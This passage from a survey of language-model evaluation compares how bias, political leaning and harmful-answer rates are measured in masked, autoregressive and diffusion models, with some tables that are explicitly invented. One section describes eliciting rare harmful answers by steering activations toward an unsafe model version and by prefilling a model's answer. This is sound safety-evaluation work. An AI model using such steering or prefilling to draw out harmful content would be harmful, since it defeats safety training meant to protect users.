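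Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers about sentences draw on its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a near-identical model trained from a different random seed. They found no such advantage. A model's stated opinion of a sentence and the probability it gives that sentence are therefore weak evidence of each other.

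Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that a model's sentence probabilities and its answers to prompts diverge more as the question becomes less like plain next-word prediction. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and the answers as its performance, a distinction linguists make for people. On this view, a model that fails when asked may still have learned the rule, so probabilities are the better evidence of grammatical knowledge. For dispositions, the answers matter more. If users will ask a model for its opinion of a group, its answers are the behaviour of interest, whatever probability it gives to sentences about that group.

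### Political leanings of BERT and GPT models

The best-known comparison of opinions across masked and autoregressive models is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They gave 14 language models the political compass test, a set of 62 statements that scores respondents on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. BERT and its relatives generally scored as more socially conservative than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because BERT was trained heavily on books, while later models were trained mostly on web text, which is more liberal. They add that human feedback may have shifted the most recent GPT models.

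Every prompt began "Please respond to the following statement:" and then gave the statement, but the rest of the procedure differed between masked and autoregressive models.

| | BERT-type models | GPT-type models |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | "I ___ with this statement" | "Your response:" |
| Output | Ten most probable words for the blank | Ten written replies |
| How the stance is decided | Total probability of words such as "agree" against words such as "disagree" | A separate classifier reads the replies |
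| Unclear answers | No filter | Dropped if the classifier's confidence is below 0.9 |

A general tendency to predict "agree" can skew the fill-in test. Few words besides "agree" and "disagree" fit the blank, and "agree" is the more common of the two. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 and "disagree" 0.2, whatever the statement is. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the study's threshold of 0.3, so the model would count as strongly agreeing with all 62 statements, including both that the rich are too highly taxed and that land shouldn't be bought and sold.

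Agreement is the conservative answer to several of the social statements, such as that good parents sometimes have to spank their children and that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. For others, such as one against criminalising marijuana possession, disagreement is the conservative answer. A tendency to agree could therefore produce a conservative score if statements of the first kind carry more weight in the total.

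The GPT models' scores were distorted in different ways. In a sample of 110 replies, human readers found a clear stance in only 80. The classifier was right about 97% of those, so it is probably not a large source of error. But dropping vague replies means the GPT scores come from the statements and replies where the model was most explicit. GPT-2's reply to the homemaker statement, for example, is about women entrepreneurs and hiring, and never addresses the statement directly.

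The difference in method could explain the whole gap between BERT and GPT models. Feng and colleagues did not test any model with both methods, so their data can't show how much of the gap it explains. They found the results moderately stable across seven prompts and several paraphrases, but a paraphrase keeps the direction of a statement, so paraphrasing would not reveal a tendency to agree. Reversing the statements would reveal it. A researcher could also give GPT-2 the fill-in test by comparing its log-likelihoods for "I agree with this statement" and "I disagree with this statement".

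Comparisons within one kind of model are more convincing. After further training on left-leaning Reddit forums, RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03. Both scores come from the fill-in test, so a difference in method can't explain the change. But the new training might have altered how readily RoBERTa agrees with statements, whatever their content.

Feng and colleagues also tested behaviour by training versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The two previously trained on left-leaning text were one to two points more accurate on hate speech against Black people than the two previously trained on right-leaning text. The earlier training text thus affected both the fill-in answers and the classifications, but this doesn't establish that any masked model's fill-in answers predict how it will classify.

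### Tendencies too rare to sample

Despite these problems, probabilities can reveal tendencies that a researcher reading a model's answers would probably miss. Angell and colleagues gave five chat models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around their safety training. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, most probable token at each step | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
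|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The second column may include false alarms, because an automatic judge rated the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate is well below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers. Rare failures matter because a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million would occur about once a day in a service with a million daily requests.

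Taking 10,000 samples per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used likelihoods to reduce the number. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled *k* answers from that version, and corrected for the difference:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i \mid c)}{Q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i)$$

*P* is the original model's probability for an answer, *Q* is the unsafe version's, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less probable under the original model. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and each is weighted by *P*/*Q* = 0.001, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. 500 samples from the original model would most likely have included no harmful answers. In the paper's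 tests, this method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The correction works only if *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of sampling the answer. PLLs can't replace them, but exact likelihoods under a fixed unmasking rule could, so the method should extend to some diffusion models.

Scoring a chosen text takes even less computation, since an autoregressive model needs only one run even if the text's probability is one in a billion. Jones and colleagues used such scores to forecast failures in larger deployments. For each request about a dangerous substance, they computed the probability of a specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, then extrapolated from the highest values. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time.

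They acknowledge that the probability of one exact sentence may not reflect the chance that the model gives useful instructions, which it could word in many other ways. The key word has a higher probability, but using it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

A probe can also test only texts that a researcher has thought of. Newer methods search for rare failures without fixing the wording in advance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts effort to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. The rarity can also lie in the input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often unusual inputs make a particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵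 and 10⁻⁹.

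## Comparing safety-relevant tendencies across architectures

One of the best-controlled comparisons of bias in masked and autoregressive models is a small study of pronouns in the Ettin suite, six matched pairs of models that Weller and colleagues trained. Both models in a pair learned from the same text, so the text can't explain any difference in their pronoun use.

### Pronouns in the Ettin suite

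The sentences came from WinoGender, a test in which a pronoun refers to one of two people. A sentence in this style would be "The nurse told the patient that she had finished the paperwork". Weller and colleagues used a subset split evenly between male and female stereotypes, and recorded whether each model chose a male, female or neutral pronoun. The masked models filled in a blank, while the autoregressive models scored complete sentences, and the version with the lowest perplexity counted as their choice.

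The masked models chose neutral pronouns much more often than the autoregressive models did. Both kinds leaned towards male pronouns, the autoregressive models slightly more so. Larger models used more female pronouns, and among the autoregressive models the male share fell steadily with size. Weller and colleagues conclude that masked training leads a model to choose neutral pronouns over female ones.

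The scoring method could be responsible instead, although in theory it shouldn't matter when the versions of a sentence differ in a single token. Those versions have the same length, so the one with the lowest perplexity also has the highest log-likelihood, and the difference between two log-likelihoods equals the slot log-odds. Two models that had learned the same distribution would therefore choose the same pronoun.

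Verbs can break this equality, because "they" takes "were" where "she" takes "was". Suppose that 50% of the sentences of one type in a text collection read "The nurse said she was tired", 40% have "they were" and 10% have "he was". An autoregressive model that compares the three grammatical sentences gives the highest probability to the one with "she". A masked model fills a blank in a sentence that already contains the verb, so it gives "she" 83% and "they" 0% before "was", but "they" 100% before "were". With a verb such as "had", which has the same form for all three pronouns, both methods give "she" 50% and "they" 40%.

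One way to test this is to separate the sentences whose verb form depends on the pronoun from those whose verb form doesn't. If the masked models choose neutral pronouns more often only before plural verbs, the scoring method is the cause. If they also do so before "had" and "would", the two kinds of model have learned different predictions. A blank before "was" pushes a masked model away from "they", so verb agreement can explain the result only if many of the blanks came before plural verbs. Weller and colleagues report only one pronoun distribution per model, so we can't tell whether many did.

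Counting only the winning pronoun can also exaggerate a small difference. If one model gives "he" 36% and "they" 34% in every sentence, and another gives "he" 34% and "they" 36%, their neutral shares are 0% and 100%. Comparing the average probability of "they" would show a difference of only two percentage points.

The suite also includes cross-trained models, which Weller and colleagues made by training finished models on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens. These cross-trained models don't settle the question, because the scoring method changes along with the objective.

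A harder test on WinoGender measures how often a model identifies the person a pronoun refers to, with chance accuracy at 50%. At 400 million parameters, the masked model scored 70.3% and its autoregressive counterpart 55.3%. At 1 billion, the scores were 68.2% and 56.7%. No smaller model in the matched pairs exceeded 57.5%. If a model is barely better than chance at identifying whether "she" is the nurse or the patient, its choice of pronoun is weak evidence of what it associates with nurses. The two largest masked models were also exactly as accurate with female pronouns as with male ones on the balanced subset, so the lean towards male pronouns doesn't appear in every measure.

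### Gender in stories by diffusion models

Masked diffusion models can write whole stories, so researchers can compare the probabilities the models assign with the text they write. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for LLaDA and Dream in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, using 180 prompts for stories about people in 60 occupations. Before each story, they ran the model once on a completely blank text and found the position most likely to hold the first gendered pronoun. They used the probabilities of female and male pronouns at that position to measure what they call the model's belief about the protagonist.

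For a manager, LLaDA's belief was 66% female. With its default sampler, only 21% of its stories about managers had a female protagonist.

Part of the distortion comes from how LLaDA selects which blanks to fill. At each step it draws a token for every blank, keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities and discards the rest, to be drawn again later. It is therefore less likely to keep a "she" drawn with a probability of 40% than a "he" drawn with a probability of 60%. Che and colleagues estimate that this rule multiplies the odds of the more probable option by about 2.3, which lowers a 40% option to 22%.

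That can't explain the manager, because the more probable option there was female. But filling in the most confident positions first also tends to produce a context that suggests a man before the model reaches the pronoun. On prompts where LLaDA's belief was close to even, 55% of protagonists were male when the model filled one blank per step, and 80% when it filled four. In another experiment, Che and colleagues had LLaDA finish partly written stories in random order. The protagonist was male in 69% of the stories that had begun in order of confidence and in 49% of those that had begun in random order.

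The belief still predicted the model's own distribution well. When Che and colleagues sampled one token at a time at temperature 1, choosing each position without regard to the token drawn, the rank correlation between the belief and the stories across occupations was 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream. Filling the positions in two different orders gave the same results, so the inconsistency found in BERT was not detectable here. This is good evidence that a masked model's probabilities can predict its behaviour, provided that the sampler doesn't distort it.

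The finding also limits where DUEL applies, because DUEL assumes that the unmasking rule picks a position before the model draws the token. LLaDA's default rule doesn't do this when the model draws tokens at random, so DUEL doesn't give the probability of stories LLaDA generates that way.

Che and colleagues included an autoregressive model, Qwen2.5-7B, for comparison. At temperature 1, it samples exactly from its own distribution, and 78.6% of its protagonists were female. Always taking the most probable token raised this only to 81.7%. LLaDA was closer to balance, with an overall share 9 to 18 points from an even split, depending on the sampler. But an overall share doesn't measure stereotyping, because a model could reach 50% by making every nurse a woman and every engineer a man. LLaDA's beliefs had a correlation of 0.80 with the real share of women in each occupation.

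Sampling mattered less for misgendering. When a prompt gave somebody's pronouns as "xe", LLaDA used other pronouns 95% of the time, close to the 96% predicted from its probabilities.

### Answers that change with the settings

Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, measured bias entirely from generated answers. They gave LLaDA, a later version called LLaDA-1.5, and Dream 10,000 questions from Open-BBQ, each about two people from different groups. In half of the questions, the context doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. For these, the bias score is

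$$s = \frac{n_{\text{stereotype}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{n_{\text{stereotype}} + n_{\text{opposite}} + n_{\text{neither}}}$$

where each *n* is the number of answers of that kind. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and a model that names the two people equally often scores 0.

The three diffusion models that Saito and colleagues tested all favoured stereotypes when the context was ambiguous and showed little bias when it was clear. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in autoregressive models. But each diffusion model's score changed by more than 40% across 24 combinations of settings, which varied the number of tokens per step, the unmasking rule and the length of the blocks in which the model writes. The settings also changed which model was the most biased. Saito and colleagues didn't test an autoregressive model, but whether one ranked above or below a given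 diffusion model could depend on the diffusion model's settings.

Some settings also caused many answers in the wrong format, particularly from Dream. The bias score excludes these answers, so it may cover a different set of questions at each setting.

Attempts to reduce the bias also show that changing the probabilities of group words can change what a model writes. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered LLaDA's score for age stereotypes from 0.465 to 0.118. Adding a penalty for giving contrasting group words different probabilities lowered it to 0.003 in one version, but another version gave 0.145. However, the training used the same kind of questions as the test, and the penalty covered the answer options themselves, so it isn't clear how far the effect would carry over to other tasks.

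### Refusals, hallucinations and DiffusionGemma

*Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, by Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues, examines how models come to refuse harmful requests, using generated text and internal network signals instead of likelihoods. They conclude that the choice between autoregressive and diffusion sampling plays a central role in safety, separately from what the model has learned. A difference in refusal rates between two models is therefore weak evidence about their training unless both generate text the same way.

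Diffusion models have so far consistently done worse than autoregressive models on hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan) found that current diffusion models hallucinated more than autoregressive models matched for architecture, size and pre-training weights. The matching rules out many explanations, but the sampler and training after the shared starting point could still contribute to the difference.

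Google's DiffusionGemma should allow an even closer comparison, because Google built it from an autoregressive model, Gemma 4. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, covers areas including hate speech, harassment and dangerous content, and reports "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the original models in nearly the same words. The card gives no rates, so readers can't tell whether the conversion changed them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) lists a systematic comparison of the two models' behaviour as an open problem.

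Comparing generated text avoids the differences between likelihoods and PLLs, but the results then depend on the sampling settings. Either way, the same underlying tendency can produce different scores in different architectures.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face this problem whenever they compare groups of people. Suppose native speakers and recent immigrants take an arithmetic test made up of word problems. The immigrants may get lower scores even if they are equally good at arithmetic, because the test also measures reading. A test has measurement invariance if its scores relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. Without invariance, a difference between the groups' averages may come from the test rather than the trait.

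In the standard model, a person with trait level η who belongs to group *g* gets a score on item *i* of

$$x_{ig} = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

The loading λ is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the average score of someone whose trait level is zero, and ε is random error. Comparing averages requires equal intercepts and equal loadings. In the arithmetic test, the reading difficulty lowers the immigrants' intercepts.

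For a stereotype test, the trait is an association that a model has learned, and the groups are masked and autoregressive models. Let *f* again be the ratio of the two candidate words' frequencies, and *a* the factor by which the context favours the rarer word. If the rest of the sentence is fixed, the differences between the two sentences' scores are

$$\text{log-likelihood:} \quad -\log f + \log a$$

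$$\text{PLL:} \quad -\log f + 2\log a$$

If log *a* is the trait, both scores have the same intercept, −log *f*, but the trait's loading is 1 for the log-likelihood difference and 2 for the PLL difference. In the earlier nurse example, where *f* is 6 and *a* is 4, the scores are −0.41 and 0.98 respectively, so they have opposite signs even though the models have the same trait value.

Psychologists check for invariance by fitting this model to the answers of many people in each group. This is harder with language models, because few are available and many are closely related. Ettin, for example, has only six matched models of each kind. Also, if every item's intercept is higher in one group by the amount that a higher trait level would add, the scores are the same as if the group had more of the trait. Telling these two cases apart requires evidence from outside the test, however much data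 the test provides.

### Designs that make the scores more alike

The easiest improvement is to put the blank at the end of the sentence, so that both kinds of model predict it from the same words. LAMA, a 2019 test of factual knowledge, uses sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". It accepts only single-token answers and ranks only tokens shared by the vocabularies of all the models compared. HONEST, from 2021, has BERT and GPT models complete sentences about women and men, and counts hurtful words among the most probable completions.

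Even then, a masked model's input usually includes a full stop after the blank, and an autoregressive model's doesn't. Suppose that after "The woman worked as a", an autoregressive model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.06 and "waitress" 0.04. "Nurse" is often followed by more words, such as "in a hospital", so a full stop comes next 30% of the time, compared with 60% for "waitress". The complete sentences have probabilities of 0.018 and 0.024, so "waitress" now ranks higher. To match the masked model's task, the researcher should include the full stop in the autoregressive score. Weller and colleagues had a similar problem when they generated answers with their masked models, which predicted the end-of-text marker so unreliably that two of the tasks needed special treatment.

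This design excludes every stereotype that can't be expressed in the last word of a sentence. The shared vocabulary also excludes rare words, including the names of many minority groups.

Another approach keeps the full sentences but adds a second pair. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) criticises tests that compare "Boys are good at math" only with the same statement about girls. A model might also score "Boys are bad at math" higher than "Girls are bad at math". The first comparison then wouldn't show that the model associates boys with being better at math. The paper therefore calls for two contrasting pairs per stereotype.

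The second pair is also useful for comparing architectures. Suppose "He is a pilot" makes up 9% of the sentences in the nurse collection and "She is a pilot" makes up 1%. The table compares "she" with "he" under each kind of score.

| Score | Nurse, she to he | Pilot, she to he | Nurse ratio divided by pilot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.67 | 0.11 | 6 |
| Pseudolikelihood | 2.67 | 0.07 | 36 |

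With the nurse pair alone, each score is higher for a different sentence. Dividing by the pilot ratio cancels the frequencies of "she" and "he", and both scores then associate nurses with women. In the standard model, this makes the intercept zero, but the loadings are still 1 and 2. One result (36) is therefore the square of the other (6), and their sizes can't be compared. In longer sentences, other words can make the scores disagree if they also affect the association. The main work is writing the sentences, because existing datasets lack the second attribute.

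A researcher can also report several scoring methods side by side, which takes only more computing time. For a dataset the size of CrowS-Pairs (3,016 sentences), assuming 20 tokens per sentence, log-likelihoods take 3,016 runs of an autoregressive model, PLLs take about 60,000 runs of a masked model, and an ELBO with 128 runs per sentence takes about 386,000. If the methods agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice between them. The researcher has to decide which one to rely on if they disagree, preferably before seeing the results.

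### Calibrators and outside criteria

Scoring a dual-objective model by both methods can show how much the choice of method affects the result. Suppose such a model has a preference rate of 60% by log-likelihood and 56% by PLL. A similar gap between an autoregressive model scored by log-likelihood and a masked model scored by PLL would then be poor evidence that the two models differ. The dual-objective model's gap is only a rough guide, because the gap varies between models, as PLL's lead on BLiMP did among Samuel and Charpentier's models.

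DiffusionGemma can't calibrate PLLs, since it doesn't use masks, but it could calibrate generated behaviour. Thakoor reports that its benchmark scores in autoregressive mode fall between those of its diffusion mode and those of Gemma 4. A researcher could therefore put the same requests to all three. In an invented example, the rates of harmful answers might be:

| Model and mode | Harmful answers |
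|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 2% |
| DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | 3% |
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion | 5% |

The extra training would account for one point of the increase, and the switch to diffusion for the other two. This comparison needs no new training, but it would apply to only one family of models, and each rate would still depend on the sampling settings.

The remaining option is a criterion that doesn't come from the model's probabilities. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) used a personality questionnaire that people in 48 countries had also answered. It measured how far six language models' gender stereotypes departed from the human data, and found that the models' stereotyping covered a range about 2.5 times as wide as the differences between countries. This scale doesn't depend on architecture, but it requires models that can answer a questionnaire,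 which rules out BERT. A model that matches a population may also simply reproduce that population's prejudices.

Generated behaviour is the most direct criterion for a model that people use to write, but it takes much more computation to measure. For one prompt, Che and colleagues needed 11,520 runs of the model to produce 120 stories, but only one to measure its belief. The generated text must also be judged. Che and colleagues used another language model for this, and its judgements agreed with those of human readers on 98.5% of a sample.

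### A diffusion model that seems less biased

Imagine a paper which claims that a masked diffusion model is less biased than an autoregressive one. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, their preference rates are 55% and 61%. The diffusion score is an ELBO with 16 runs per sentence, and the autoregressive score is a log-likelihood. Another researcher repeats the comparison in several ways, with these invented results:

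| Measurement | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 55% | 61% |
| ELBO with 256 runs | 58% | 61% |
| Exact likelihood, left to right, for both | 60% | 61% |
| The same likelihoods, with two pairs per stereotype | 64% | 64% |
| Stereotypical protagonists in stories, one token per step | 66% | 67% |
| Stereotypical protagonists in stories, four tokens per step | 78% | – |

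Half of the original gap came from using too few runs, since noise pulls a preference rate towards 50%. Most of the rest disappears when both models predict each word from the same context. The last percentage point could easily be due to chance with 1,000 pairs. The second pair removes the effect of group frequency, which had hidden some of the association. This raises both rates and leaves no gap between them.

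The stories contradict the original claim. When the diffusion model writes one token at a time, its stories contain about as much stereotyping as the autoregressive model's, but at four tokens per step they contain more. A company that chose the diffusion model for its lower preference rate and then ran it at the faster setting would get the more biased of the two systems.

If the six-point gap had remained after every check, the researcher could say that this diffusion model is less biased than this autoregressive one in the situations tested. To attribute the difference to diffusion training, the researcher would need several matched pairs of models trained from different random seeds. That takes a lot of computing even for small models. The 1-billion-parameter Ettin models took up to about 40 days each to train on four Nvidia H100 processors.
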